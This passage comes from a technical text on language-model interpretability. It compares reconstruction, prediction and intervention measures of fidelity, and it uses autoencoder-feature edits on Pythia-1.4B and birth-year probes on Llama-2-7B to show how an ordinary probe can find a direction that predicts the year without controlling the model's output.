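These studies use three measures of fidelity. Reconstruction measures how close the reduced activations are to the originals. Prediction measures whether the model gives the same outputs when it runs on the reduced activations. Intervention measures whether changing a direction changes the output in the way the explanation implies. A reduction can do well on one measure and badly on another, even when it isn't tested on unfamiliar inputs like those on which the bracket models failed.

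GPT-2 with 256 dimensions shows the gap between reconstruction and prediction. An experiment with Pythia-1.4B shows that the success of interventions can vary even when both stay the same. Delisle and Tan tried to make the model switch between "is" and "are" by copying the values of five autoencoder features from a sentence with a different subject. They counted an edit as successful only if it changed the verb and a similar edit based on a different noun did not. No edit succeeded when they picked the five from the 50 features that ranked highest in importance, but 31.9% succeeded when they first excluded the features that overlapped with the dominant component. They used the same autoencoder in both cases, so its reconstruction and prediction scores were identical.

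A probe can fail in the same way. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, looked for the direction that Llama-2-7B uses for a person's year of birth. They gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and recorded which decade it predicted. To test a direction v, they took the activation a for one person and replaced its value along v with another person's:

a + (v·a′ − v·a) v

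If the first person was born in the 1920s and the second in the 1980s, the predicted decade should move from 2 towards 8. The new value along v is one that really occurs, unlike the grid points in the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, and all other directions keep their original values.

| How the researchers found the direction | Error in reading the year | Error after the swap | Variance along the direction |
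|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Training on the swaps themselves | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The ordinary probe read the year most accurately from the data used to fit it, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. On new prompts, its reading error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the probe with the penalty. A test on new data would have exposed the problem here, but not in a small transformer the researchers also studied. There, the ordinary probe read new data better than the penalised one and still had no effect on the output.

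The formula for the probe's weight on each principal component explains the failure:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of prompts and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is zero for an ordinary probe. Suppose one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the birth year, while another has a variance of 0.01 and an accidental covariance of 0.005. The ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.25 and 0.5, so the accidental one dominates. With the penalty the researchers chose, λ/n is 1.25, and the weights become 0.19 and 0.004.

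The results for PCA are mixed. The directions that changed the output had far more variance than the one that only revealed the year, so a signal in a low-variance direction warrants some suspicion until it has been tested by intervention. But the best penalised probe made little use of the first principal component, which had about 6,700 times as much variance as the probe's direction. Even the direction trained on the swaps removed only about half of the error, so moving along one direction gives only partial control over the year the model predicts.
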